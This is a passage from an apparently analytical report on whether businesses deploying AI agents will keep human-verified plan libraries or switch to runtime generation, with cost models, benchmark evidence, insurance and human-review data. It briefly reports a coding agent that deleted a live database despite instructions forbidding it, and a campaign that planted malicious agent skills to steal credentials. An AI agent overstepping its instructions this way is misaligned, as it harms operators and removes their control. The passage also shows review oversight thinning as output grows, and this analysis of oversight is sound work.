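|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | below $89 | $89 to $375 | above $375 |
| 0.5% | below $535 | $535 to $1,500 | above $1,500 |
| 0.2% | below $6,292 | never | above $6,292 |

When generated plans have an error rate of 0.2%, they are as accurate as stored ones, so full generation always costs less than the mixed system. The strict library is still cheapest when L is above $6,292, but only because staff in the model never make mistakes. If staff also get 0.2% of their cases wrong, full generation is cheapest at any L.

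### Why a fallback comes first

The choice between a strict library and a mixed system concerns only the uncovered requests. By the earlier condition g + pL < h, the model handles them more cheaply than staff if

L < (h − g)/p = $7.50/0.02 = $375.

This condition leaves out upkeep because the shop has to maintain its plans whether or not it adds a fallback. Even if maintenance became as hard as it was at DEC, that would give the shop no reason to add one. The first premise of the argument for erosion is that upkeep gets more expensive, which matters only when the shop decides whether to keep its existing plans.

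The shop can make that decision one plan at a time. Each time a stored plan runs instead of a generated one, the shop saves g plus (p − s)L. A plan therefore pays for itself if the number of requests it serves in a year is more than

w/[g + (p − s)L] = 160/(0.50 + 0.018L).

If L is $100, a plan needs about 70 requests a year to break even. In the 1/rank example, about 146 of the 1,000 plans reach that number, and they cover 57% of requests. A mixed system that stores only those plans would cost about $143,000 a year, compared with $235,200 with all 1,000 plans and $250,000 with none. The $89 threshold applies only if the shop must keep the whole library or none of it.

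If the model's error rate falls to 0.5%, a plan needs 200 requests to pay for itself, and the shop would keep 51 plans that cover 46% of requests. If generated plans become as accurate as stored ones, 31 stored plans still pay for themselves, because each run saves 50 cents. These figures assume that every plan costs the same to maintain and that running one doesn't use a model. If so, as models improve, the shop first adds a fallback and then shrinks its library, keeping the plans for the most common requests longest.

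### Falling prices

The fourth premise was that generation fills the gaps ever more cheaply and reliably. The evidence on cost is good. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) combined past prices with the number of tokens (small pieces of text) that models used to complete standard tests. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten a year. They attribute a factor of about three to better algorithms, and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses their estimate of the algorithmic factor for one science test, which is 3.22 (90% confidence interval 1.54 to 6.75).

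Other measures give very different rates. The research group Epoch AI had earlier found that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and the score, but warned that the fastest falls might not last. Gundlach and colleagues got lower figures partly because they counted the extra tokens that newer models use to reason. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) estimated that token prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier models. These are falls by a factor of only 1.9 and 1.6 a year, probably because the models sold in each tier also get better. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reported that the three largest AI companies all cut prices in the summer of 2026, and that OpenAI cut its cheapest model's input price by 80%.

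Training has also become more efficient. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale of capability and estimated that the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability falls about sixfold a year, with a range from no improvement to a factor of 50. This lets more companies train a model that is good enough for refunds, which should increase competition, but it is not itself a fall in the price of a request.

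Lower model prices do little to encourage a fallback, however. Even if the model were free, the threshold between the strict library and the mixed system would rise only from $375 to $400, because staff already cost 16 times as much as a generated plan. Prices have a larger effect on how many stored plans the shop keeps once it has a fallback. If generated plans are as accurate as stored ones, cutting the cost of a generated plan from 50 cents to 5 cents reduces the number of stored plans worth keeping from 31 to 3.

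An operator that always buys the best model may see no savings. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on these tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. Epoch AI has argued that such costs needn't persist, since the price of any given capability falls quickly after it first appears. But the operator still has to choose whether to pay less for the same error rate or more for a lower one.

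The research and advisory firm Gartner (2026) forecasts that by 2030 a customer-service case resolved by generative AI will cost more than $3, which is more than many offshore human agents cost. It expects data centres to become more expensive, AI companies to end subsidised prices, and harder cases to need more tokens and skilled staff. Gartner's figure includes more than the cost of writing a plan, but if g were $3, the threshold for a fallback would fall to $250, and full generation would cost more than the mixed system at any L. A company whose offshore staff cost less than the model would have no financial reason to add a fallback.

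### Slower gains in reliability

The error rate matters far more than the price. Cutting the error rate from 2% to 0.5% raises the threshold for a fallback fourfold, to $1,500. But there is much less evidence on error rates than on prices.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. One set of tasks covered general work such as web research, and the other simulated airline customer service, including refunds and cancellations. Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made some of the tools fail.

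A model's consistency score on a task was (2q − 1)², where q is the share of attempts that succeeded. A model that succeeds four times out of five scores only 0.36, while one that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. Consistency remained low in all the models, and many still did worse when only the wording of a request changed. Overall reliability, which combined consistency with robustness and the accuracy of the models' own confidence estimates, improved only slightly over the two years, with moderate gains in customer service and barely any in general work.

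The study's count of broken rules is closer to what a shop needs than the overall score, which is not an estimate of p. The overall score drops when an agent takes the same steps in a different order, even though the order doesn't matter to the shop if the refund is right. The newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones, but wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation.

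The test is also too small to settle the question. It used only 26 of the 50 customer-service tasks, because the others contained errors, and ran each one five times, for a total of 130 runs. Even if there were no failures, the 3/n rule of thumb would show only that the failure rate was below about 2.3%. The shop therefore couldn't use the benchmark to tell whether its model belonged in the 2% row or the 0.2% row of the table above. Its own records would be a better guide, if somebody checks the outcomes.

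If tokens get cheaper, an operator could use more of them to improve reliability, for example by having a second model check each plan. *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) gives reason to doubt that this is worthwhile. The paper calculates the expected cost of one correct answer by dividing the cost of an attempt by its chance of success. By that measure, taking a majority vote among several answers, or having a model revise its own, was rarely worth the cost for models released up to early 2025.

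Cost-of-pass suits problems where a wrong answer only means trying again. A 50-cent plan that succeeds 98% of the time has a cost-of-pass of 51 cents. If the shop acts on the plan and a mistake costs $100, the average cost per plan, including mistakes, is $2.50. A 50-cent check would then pay for itself if it lowered the error rate by more than half a percentage point. It would help less if the model doing the check tended to make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the plan.

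### Where the sum can mislead

In the cost model, uncovered requests are no harder than others, but requests that no plan fits are often unusual. In the general tasks that Rabanser and colleagues tested, AI models became somewhat worse at judging their own success as difficulty rose, and their use of resources became less predictable. Suppose that an uncovered request costs $12 for a person to handle and $1.50 for the AI, which gets 6% of them wrong. The error cost above which a human fallback is cheaper then falls from $375 to $175. If people get 2% of these harder cases wrong, it rises to about $263. The threshold can therefore be too high if it is based on the AI's average error rate, or too low if it is based on perfect staff.

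The calculation also assumes that the agent always recognises an uncovered request. If it instead runs an unsuitable stored plan for 5% of these requests, as in an earlier example, and each case counts as a wrong action, the strict library and the mixed system each make 1,200 more mistakes a year. Full generation is then cheapest if a mistake costs less than about $451, and the strict library is cheapest above that, so the mixed system is never the cheapest option.

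L is an average, and rare disasters can dominate it. Suppose 9,999 of every 10,000 wrong actions cost $50 each and the other costs $10 million, perhaps because the agent exposes every customer's bank details. L is then about $1,050, which favours the strict library. But a mixed system that makes 632 mistakes a year has a 73% chance of getting through five years without such a disaster. The operator would then estimate L at $50 from its records, and full generation would look cheapest.

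Rabanser and colleagues left safety violations out of their overall score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time can still do catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%. They cite a Replit coding agent that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. A stored plan can limit the size of a mistake as well as its frequency. For example, the shop's refund plan never pays more than $200, although ordinary code could enforce the same limit on generated plans.

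Errors may also cluster, which makes a bad year more likely without changing the average cost. A fault in the shop's most common stored plan would affect about 28 customers a day until somebody noticed. That fault would stay in one shop, but a fault in a widely used model can affect thousands of companies at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 80% of deployments depend on three model providers. The difference matters a great deal to an insurer that covers many shops, though hardly at all to a single shop.

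Finally, the operator counts only its own losses. The shop loses money when it wrongly grants a refund, but the customer bears the loss when the shop wrongly refuses one. Suppose a wrong action costs $500 in total, of which customers bear $200. The shop then sets L at $300 and chooses the mixed system, although counting the full $500 would favour the strict library. An operator that considers only its own losses also has little reason to notice when its agent refuses too many refunds.

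### Time to market, rivals and specialists

The model starts with a finished library. If each new plan took eight hours to write and check, 1,000 plans would cost $800,000 and take one person more than four years. A new operator could start generating plans almost immediately. An established operator has already spent the money, so the expense gives it no reason to drop its library. The expense mainly discourages new operators from building one. Strict libraries could therefore become rarer across an industry even if no existing library erodes.

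In TechRadar's *AI's trillion dollar token reckoning*, an opinion piece from August 2026, Mark Samson writes that for two years companies accepted high AI costs to reach the frontier before their competitors. He thinks they can't keep doing so. Fear of errors also slows adoption. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their adoption of AI for this reason.

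Competitors can also raise the cost of passing requests to staff. The $8 covers an employee's time but not the profit lost when a customer has to wait until Monday and shops elsewhere. If 1% of the 24,000 customers with uncovered requests leave, and each would have brought in $100 of profit, the shop loses $24,000 a year. That adds $1 to the cost of each uncovered request and raises the fallback threshold to $425. The effect would be much larger if a rival advertised instant answers to everything, because customers might then expect them everywhere.

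Maintaining the shop's library takes 1,600 hours a year, or about one full-time job. The $100 hourly rate doesn't include the risk that the only person who understands the plans will leave, as happened at Mary Kay. Language models could reduce the hours by drafting the changes. Generating plans also requires scarce staff, who have to test the model and investigate its mistakes. Gartner expects AI costs to rise partly because talent is expensive.

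### Liability and insurance

Liability law can make an operator pay for losses that would otherwise fall on outsiders. After Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer false information about a refund, the airline had to pay 812 Canadian dollars (about US$600). A shop that expected to pay that much for every mistake would keep a strict library unless its model's error rate was below about 1.25%. But few customers take a refund dispute to a tribunal, so the average loss per mistake is probably much lower.

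The operator usually can't recover such losses from the company that made the model. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the US think tank CSIS, notes that OpenAI's standard terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If the shop spent $12,000 a year on generated plans, it could recover at most $12,000, however large the loss. In the EU, a proposed directive on AI liability would have made it easier for victims to get compensation, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. A revised directive on product liability does cover software.

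Insurance could cover an operator's largest losses, but many US insurers are preparing to exclude AI. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), insurers are seeking permission to use standard clauses that remove cover for several kinds of damage caused by generative AI. CSIS reports that state regulators approved more than 80% of requests for AI exclusions. It is still unclear how many insurers will use them. A lawyer interviewed by Insurance Journal expects rapid adoption but thinks some insurers may charge extra for the risk instead.

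An insurance exclusion for AI may also apply to an operator that uses a strict library. One insurer's clause excludes "any actual or alleged use" of AI, which would include a language model that only selects approved plans. Such a clause still gives operators some reason to prefer a strict library, because they bear more of each loss under the clause and a strict library produces fewer losses.

Insurers could favour approved plans more directly by charging less to insure them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends basing prices partly on a system's design and safeguards, though Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance. Edinburgh Futures Institute's *Thinking Fintech & Financial services* suggests underwriters may want companies to classify AI systems by how much they do without human approval, and to assess the impact of every modification. A strict library would do well under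 that classification, but assessing every modification could make it more expensive, because the shop changes 400 plans a year.

Insurers may need the agent to have a narrow job rather than a checked plan. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, argue that an insurer can price an agent's risk only if the agent has a defined role, limited permissions and a record of comparable work. On their account, automation is worthwhile if its benefit exceeds the insurance premium, the cost of controls and the remaining risk, and a person should review an action if the expected loss prevented exceeds the cost of the review. When they applied such controls to records of 1,000 coding tasks, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases fell by 72%. They calculated these losses using their own pricing rules because insurers do not yet have a history of real claims.

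An agent that writes its own refund plans could meet all of those conditions. Shared models are a harder problem for the insurer, because selling more policies doesn't remove the risk that all the insured agents fail together. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a model fault that raises the expected claim by $10,000 at every insured company. Under a formula from Xu and colleagues, the standard deviation of the average claim never falls below about $995, however many companies the insurer covers. Shops that use their own stored plans are less likely to fail together, so an insurer could reasonably charge them less.

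Approved plans could also help after a loss. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* describes likely disputes in which an operator blames the system's developer and the developer says the operator set it up badly. A record of the approved plan would show whether the agent had departed from it.

The history of cyber insurance suggests that insurers may not reward such precautions. CSIS cites a 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, set shallow security requirements, and enforced them inconsistently. If AI insurers compete in the same way, an operator with a strict plan library may pay the same premium as one without.

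## Plan libraries written and maintained by AI

The shop in the cost model pays people to change and check its plans. A language model could instead write the plans, test them and remove the bad ones. That possibility is the strongest objection to the first premise of the argument for erosion, that a library costs more to keep current as it grows. Better models make runtime generation more attractive, but they may make stored plans cheaper too.

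### Upkeep when a model drafts the plans

In the cost model, changing and checking one plan takes a person four hours and costs $400. If a model drafts the change for $4 and a person checks it for an hour, the change costs $104. With 40% churn, the average plan then costs $41.60 a year to maintain instead of $160. When a wrong action costs $100, a plan pays for itself at about 18 requests a year instead of 70. On these figures, better models would enlarge the library, with the number of plans worth storing rising from 146 to 564 and their coverage from 57% to 71%.

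The person's hour now makes up 96% of the cost of a change. Without it, a plan costs $1.60 a year. If unchecked plans were as accurate as checked ones, the shop could afford a plan for every one of its 10,000 kinds of request, including those that arrive once a year. If they were only as accurate as plans generated at run time, each use of a stored plan would save only the 50 cents that generation costs, but 3,192 plans would still pay for themselves and cover 88% of requests. Cheap drafting therefore gives the shop a reason both to keep its library and to stop checking it. How much the shop would lose by not checking depends on how good the model's plans are, and most of the evidence on that comes from skills, the packages of instructions and code that agents can load.

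### Why a skill is weaker than a binding plan

At first, an agent sees only each skill's name and a short description. If it judges a skill useful for the task, it loads the full instructions and decides how to apply them.

In *SoK*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) define a skill as S = (C, π, T, R). C is the condition under which the skill applies, π is the procedure, T is the stopping condition, and R is the interface through which an agent or program calls the skill. They note that C and π correspond to the context conditions and recipes of BDI agents. A refund skill could therefore contain everything in the shop's refund plan.

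BDI programs and skills differ in how they enforce a plan. A BDI program tests the plan's condition and runs its steps. With a typical skill, the model reads the condition and steps and has to follow them itself, so it can misjudge the condition, pay before the parcel arrives, or never open the skill file. A script inside the skill runs exactly as written, but only if the model calls it. An operator can make a skill binding by having ordinary code check the condition and block any payment that doesn't come from the approved script.

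Agents can also use skills written by strangers. Jiang and colleagues describe ClawHavoc, a campaign in which attackers put nearly 1,200 malicious skills into a major agent marketplace and stole access keys, browser passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.

### Skills written by people and by agents

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much skills help agents on 87 tasks in eight fields, from cybersecurity to office work. Contributors supplied skills from public repositories or their own experience. The skills had to explain how to handle a class of problems without giving away the answer to the task. The task instructions never mentioned the skills, so the agent had to find them. A program marked each attempt pass or fail.

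Across 18 combinations of model and agent software, human-curated skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. For three of the combinations, Li and colleagues also had the agent write its own skills and then attempt the task with only those skills.

| Agent software and model | No skills | Human-curated skills | Self-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 61.2% | 34.9% |
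| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 66.5% | 35.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 60.8% | 24.5% |

Human-curated skills raised results by 18 to 25 percentage points in these three cases, while self-written skills lowered them by 8 to 12 points. Li and colleagues found three causes for the drop: the agent never discovered some of the skills it had written, writing them took effort away from the task, and some contained confident mistakes. The first two matter less for a plan library, because ordinary code can select plans and the operator can have them written in advance. Confident mistakes matter more, because a program runs a bad plan as written, whereas a model can recognize bad advice and ignore it.

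The effects were smaller in the first version of the benchmark, from February 2026. Jiang and colleagues quote an average gain of 16.2 points from curated skills and a loss of 1.3 points from self-generated ones. The agents in that version used a simpler method to write their skills, so the larger loss later in the year doesn't show that newer models are worse at writing skills.

Curated skills helped most in natural science (28.8 points) and least in mathematics (9.7 points). Li and colleagues attribute such differences to how much specialised procedure the models had already learned in training. A shop's returns policy is an extreme case of knowledge that a model lacks, because the shop can change it at any time.

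### Skills improved by trial and error

The agents in SkillsBench wrote their skills without seeing whether they worked. Later methods let a model test a skill and revise it after looking at the failures. *SkillEvolver* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, May 2026) reported a pass rate of 56.9% on 83 of the SkillsBench tasks with skills made this way, compared with 43.6% for human-curated skills. Each skill cost about $4 to produce. The human-curated skills still did better on a quarter of the tasks, typically ones with highly specialised conventions.

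The best result so far came in October, when *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reached 60.7% on the same 83 tasks, against 56.4% with human-curated skills and 45.5% with none. The method starts with a skill that names the task and gives only generic advice. An agent tries the task with this skill, and a second agent, the "meta agent", reads the record of the attempt to work out what went wrong. The meta agent then writes one or two revised skills and tests them. A separate reviewer, which hasn't seen the meta agent's reasoning, rejects revisions that change nothing important, that agents never load, or that are unusable. The meta agent chooses which version to build on and repeats the process, up to a limit of four revisions per skill.

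The instructions for this procedure are themselves a skill, and the meta agent had already used the procedure to improve them. With the original instructions, the pass rate was 55.9%, slightly lower than with the human-curated skills.

The method needs a program that can score every attempt. The meta agent can also read the tests and reference answers for its practice tasks. In one task, agents had to export the parts of a 3D scene, and with the starting skill they failed every test attempt. The meta agent learned from the practice task's reference answer which group each part belonged to and which coordinates to use. It wrote these rules and a script into the skill, and agents then passed all five attempts. To give a model the same help, the shop would need a large set of past requests for which somebody had recorded the right outcome, so people would spend less time writing plans and more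 time writing correct answers.

Some of the gain could come from fitting the skills to the benchmark. Tao and colleagues had the method practise on one set of tasks and tested it on another, so it could not just memorise the answers. But the practice tasks were variants of the test tasks, and the method made a separate skill for each one. The human contributors had the harder job of writing skills for whole classes of problems.

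The optimised skills' lead is also narrow. The 4.3-point gap equals about 18 of the 415 attempts, and 3.1 of those points come from the five mathematics tasks, where the optimised skills scored 92% and the human-curated ones 40%. On the other 78 tasks, the lead was about 1.3 points. Human-curated skills did better in cybersecurity, natural science and finance.

Some evidence counts against fitting. The optimised skills kept their lead when Tao and colleagues changed the model (66.5% against 61.2%) or the agent software (56.9% against 53.3%), although the tasks were the same. *FreeEvolve* (2026) reports that instructions for improving skills, which an AI system learned in one set of environments, also worked in others. This suggests that a procedure for improving skills can transfer to new work, which is what an operator would need.

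The ranking of human-curated and AI-written skills is less stable. When Tao and colleagues reran SkillEvolver with a different model and agent software, it went from leading human-curated skills by 13 points to trailing them by 2. These results suggest that models can now match people at writing skills for tasks with reliable automatic tests. For tasks without such tests, SkillsBench, where self-written skills lowered performance, is still the better guide.

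Maintaining a library over a series of tasks is harder than perfecting one skill. In *SkillFlow*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 166 tasks in 20 families. The models began each family with no skills and updated their library after every task, using written feedback on their mistakes. Six models did better than they had without skills, one did the same and four did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 8.4 points, while GPT 5.3 Codex lost 6.0 points even though it used a stored skill in 85% of tasks. Operators therefore can't assume that a frequently used library helps.

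### How SELM maintains a library

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SELM*, automated the whole cycle of upkeep. Their system keeps two numbers for each skill: a utility score, based on results, and a confidence score, based on votes. It repeats six steps:

1. **Select.** The system picks three skills for each task by their relevance and utility.
2. **Run.** The agent attempts the task, and a program scores the result from 0 to 1. The system then updates the utility of each skill used: new utility = 0.6 × old utility + 0.4 × average score.
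3. **Analyse.** The system picks out the attempts whose scores differ most from the utility of the skills used. A model looks for patterns in them, one kind of task at a time.
4. **Edit.** A model proposes up to five new skills and three edits, can delete skills, and votes existing skills up or down.
5. **Validate.** The system tries the changed library on tasks held back for the purpose and keeps the changes only if the average score rises.
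6. **Retire.** Skills with low utility or negative confidence go to a "graveyard", and the system won't accept a new skill under the same name.

If the shop's refund skill had a utility of 0.8 and a change to the courier's tracking codes cut its success rate to 30%, its utility would fall to 0.60 after one round and 0.48 after two. The skill would come up for repair even if nobody noticed the new codes. Nobody at Mary Kay could do this maintenance after the director left.

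Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy on a spreadsheet-editing test was 44.3% without skills, 46.1% with an expert's written guide and 56.8% with SELM. The guide was a single document, so the comparison doesn't show that SELM would beat a well-kept library written by people. SELM was also limited to 30 skills, far fewer than the shop's 1,000 plans.

Hu and colleagues then removed one part of the system at a time. Without the validation step, accuracy fell to 42.5%, which was worse than having no skills at all. Automatic editing was useful only because the validation step tested the edits. The utility score also has a weakness, because it measures how often tasks succeed and not how much the skill contributed. A good plan for difficult disputes could score badly and end up in the graveyard, while a useless plan for easy requests stayed in the library.

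Song, Pu and Zhao (2026), in *SkillOps*, used fixed rules, which need less computation. Their program merges duplicates, repairs skills that often fail, removes little-used copies, and adds missing checks and converters between incompatible skills. It can process 2,000 skills in less than a second. On simulated household tasks, their complete agent succeeded 79.5% of the time with this maintenance and 71.9% without it. When they gave the tidied library to seven other agents, success rose by only 0 to 2.9 points. They also planted defects in larger versions of their library, and planted defects are probably easier to find than real ones. Tidying a library already takes little computation, but it does much less than finding out whether the plans are right.

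### How much the tests cover

None of SELM's six steps requires a person's approval. Tao and colleagues recommend that people review, before deployment, what optimised skills do and when agents load them. A plan that a competent person has reviewed in this way is hand-verified, whoever wrote it. If tests replace that person, the result depends on how much the tests cover.

Alibaba Cloud publishes skills that guide agents through jobs such as setting up a server, and it measures how much of each skill its tests cover. *Are Production Cloud Skills Adequately Tested?* (Si, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. Three AI agents separately list every instruction in a skill that a test could check, and people correct the combined list. Another agent marks which items each test should exercise, and people correct that too. The score is the share of items that at least one test covers.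 A skill needs a score of 80% before it can go on to the remaining release checks.

Of 157 skills, 57 (36%) failed their first assessment. The median score was 91%, but one in ten scored about 39% or less. The skills were still in development, and Alibaba Cloud sent back those that failed for more work, so the figures don't describe what customers received.

The shop's refund plan shows how the score works. It contains six actions: send the label, check for the parcel, tell the customer the request has lapsed, pay, send the confirmation, and pass failures to staff. One test of a successful refund covers four of the six, or 67%. A second test with a late parcel raises the score to 83%, so the plan passes, although nobody has tested what happens when the payment fails. Even 100% would not prove the plan correct, because an action counts as covered if a test should trigger it, and the action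 can still go wrong. The list also comes from the skill, so it can't include a rule on made-to-order goods that the author forgot.

### Human review when output doubles

Alibaba Cloud's process needs people at two points for every skill, and Si and colleagues name reducing that effort as future work. The best evidence on what happens when the review workload grows faster than the staff again comes from software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double each engineer's output of code changes within a year. Output per developer reached about twice its earlier level in April 2026.

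By then the total number of changes had grown 3.1-fold, partly because more people were writing code. The number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as much to review.

| Share of code changes with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

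The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed capacity for careful review and to have approved the additional changes with little scrutiny.

This did not visibly harm the code. The company reversed changes no more often than before, and fixes after release stayed flat. Human review may have been adding little, or automated review may have replaced it well. These measures may also be too coarse, since a company reverses a change only after somebody notices the problem. A wrongly refused refund is even easier to miss than a software fault, because the customer may give up.

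Other evidence supports this. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code repositories for AI research and found less human review where there were more signs of automation. Among the contributors it calls "fleet operators", the share of changes that another person reviewed fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

Having AI do some of the reviewing may not reduce the burden on human reviewers. In a survey of developers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found no support for the idea that AI review removes the difficulty of handling a higher volume of reviews. The survey can't settle whether AI review helps, because overloaded teams may be more likely to adopt it.

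### Ten times as many plan changes

If the shop stored a plan for each of its 10,000 kinds of request, the same 40% churn would produce 4,000 changes a year instead of 400. Checking them at an hour each would take 4,000 hours, or two and a half full-time jobs. The person who now maintains the library works 1,600 hours a year. If a model did all the drafting and this person only reviewed, each change would get 24 minutes. If the shop had already cut the job to the 400 hours that checking used to take, each change would get six minutes.

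With 400 hours, the shop can have someone spend six minutes reviewing every change or an hour reviewing each of a tenth of them. Suppose 2% of the changes are faulty, or 80 a year, and that a one-hour review catches 90% of faults and a six-minute review catches 30%.

| Use of 400 hours | Faults caught | Faults missed |
|---|---|---|
| Six minutes on every change | 24 | 56 |
| An hour on a random tenth | 7 | 73 |
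| An hour on the riskiest tenth, if it contains half the faults | 36 | 44 |

A quick look at every change beats a full check of a random sample if the quick look catches more than 9% of faults. The shop would do better still by spending its review hours on the plans most likely to go wrong, or on those that can lose the most money. All three options are far worse than spending an hour on each change, which would leave eight faults.

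### What a reduced check still guarantees

When someone approves every change in six minutes, a person still has the chance to stop each plan before it runs, and the shop records who approved it. The reviewer will probably notice a plan that pays before the parcel arrives. But the library has eroded, because with less thorough review the shop can no longer be sure that a competent person has examined each plan and thought about the cases it lets through.

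If people check only a sample, most plans are no longer hand-verified, and the library has eroded even if every action still comes from a stored plan. A random sample does let the shop estimate how often the drafting process goes wrong. If careful reviews of 400 randomly chosen changes found no faults, and the reviewers missed nothing, the fault rate would probably be below 3/400, or 0.75%. That would still allow up to 30 faulty changes among the 4,000, and it would not show that any particular plan is correct. The estimate also goes out of date when the shop switches to a new model. Checking the riskiest plans instead gives a poorer estimate of the overall fault rate, but it keeps those plans hand-verified.

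People can also check the specification, the tests and rules that every plan must satisfy. This work grows with the number of rules, not the number of plans, so one person might manage it for a library of any size. Software can then test every new plan against the specification and prove that some plans obey certain rules. The guarantee covers only what people wrote down and tested. If the same model writes both the plan and its tests, it can leave the rule on made-to-order goods out of both, and the plan will pass.

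## What companies deploying agents have chosen

The fifth premise of the argument for erosion is that operators choose the option that costs them least and few obligations prevent them from doing so. The cost model shows what an operator should do if it knows its error rates and losses, but operators rarely know either. Their actual choices are a better test of the premise, although the most detailed evidence on those choices covers only eight months of 2025.

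### Agents in production in 2025

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 people who build agents, both conducted from April to November 2025. Fourteen of the teams had an agent in production, and the other six were piloting one with real users. The main results come from the 86 survey respondents who described a system in production or pilot use.

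In 16 of the 20 cases, developers fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent, which helps clinicians get insurers to approve treatment, always looks up the patient's coverage, then checks whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The model decides how to do each task but cannot change the order. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and that agent worked in an isolated environment where automated checks tested its output.

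The survey supports this. Of the 60 people who answered a question about how long their agent works alone, 68% said it takes at most 10 steps before a person intervenes, including 47% who said fewer than five. Interviewed teams said they kept these limits on purpose, giving up some capability so they could control the agent.

Labor costs did influence these companies. When asked why they had built an agent, 80% mentioned productivity and 72% mentioned fewer hours of human work, while only 12% mentioned reducing risk. But the price of the model hardly mattered to the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed. Most used the best proprietary models they could get, because even those cost little compared with the doctors' or engineers' time they saved. This fits the cost model, in which the price of generation barely affected the case for a fallback.

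The claim that operators face few binding constraints also holds up fairly well. When practitioners ranked their development challenges, 38% put technical performance (which includes reliability) first, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. These figures probably understate the influence of rules, because a company that has already dealt with its regulator might not call compliance a challenge. Still, most of these companies seem to restrict their agents because they don't trust them to work reliably, and a company can drop such a restriction as soon as it decides they are reliable enough.

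Two findings suggest that opinions will change slowly. Some teams found that a newer model broke an agent they had tuned to an older one, and one of them ran both models side by side. Many teams also had no quick way to tell whether their agent was right. If an agent that handles insurance approvals makes a mistake, it may come to light only months later, through a financial loss or a patient's delayed treatment. Three-quarters of the interviewed teams had no standard set of test cases, so they would struggle to show that a better model could be trusted with more freedom. Pan and colleagues think human involvement could last as a deliberate design principle, not just as a stopgap.

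The sample has serious limits. Pan and colleagues found their first interviewees through their own professional network, and most of the teams were in the Americas. Survey respondents came largely from agent-building events, an online course and social media. The 68% would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points even if the 60 respondents were a random sample, which they weren't. Pan and colleagues advise against treating their figures as estimates of how common each practice is. The study also covered only agents that had reached users. If companies tend to cancel unrestricted agents before launch, the agents that do launch will look cautiously designed even if most developers aren't cautious.

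The study also predates today's much stronger models. Teams mentioned Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, the best available to them at the time, so the study shows what operators chose when their models were less reliable than current ones.

The 16 fixed workflows are not all libraries of hand-verified plans. In the insurance example, a person chose the three tasks, but the model works out how to review medical necessity while it handles the case, and nobody has approved that part in advance. The figure on steps is even weaker evidence of where plans come from, because the 68% includes both agents that improvise eight actions before asking for approval and agents that run an eight-step plan a manager has read. The study is good evidence that operators limited their agents in 2025, but it doesn't show how many used a strict library.

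### Salesforce adds fixed steps

Companies usually build agents on a vendor's software, so the vendor's design affects how much freedom the agents get. Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, moved towards fixed steps while models were improving.

Salesforce's agent-building product, Agentforce, originally relied on a language model to interpret plain-English instructions. In October 2025 the company announced Agent Script, a language for writing parts of an agent's behaviour as explicit rules. Winkelmeyer (2025), in *Introducing Hybrid Reasoning with Agent Script*, gave order refunds and loan applications as examples of work that must follow strict, predictable steps. A program translates the script into a structured specification, which Salesforce's reasoning engine follows. According to Tech Brew's *How Salesforce is trying to get companies to trust agents* (2025), Salesforce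 also wanted specialists without technical training to be able to refine these agents. That would help with hand verification, because the person who knows the returns policy could read the plan.

Winkelmeyer's example is an agent that gives weather forecasts. In the old version, the model gets a paragraph of English instructions to call the forecasting tool with the user's city if the city is known. In the Agent Script version, the call takes the city from a stored variable and saves the result in another. The script also lists the two topics the agent can hand the conversation to. It still contains English instructions for the model, such as one to highlight notable trends. A shop could therefore use Agent Script to set every step of a refund, or leave most of the steps to the model.

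Around the end of 2025, The Information reported that Salesforce executives were telling customers that Agentforce sometimes works better when it relies less on language models. The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models* quotes Sanjna Parulekar, a senior vice president, as saying "We all had more confidence in LLMs a year ago". Parulekar blamed the models' randomness and their failure to follow some instructions. Agents also lost track of their task when users asked distracting questions.

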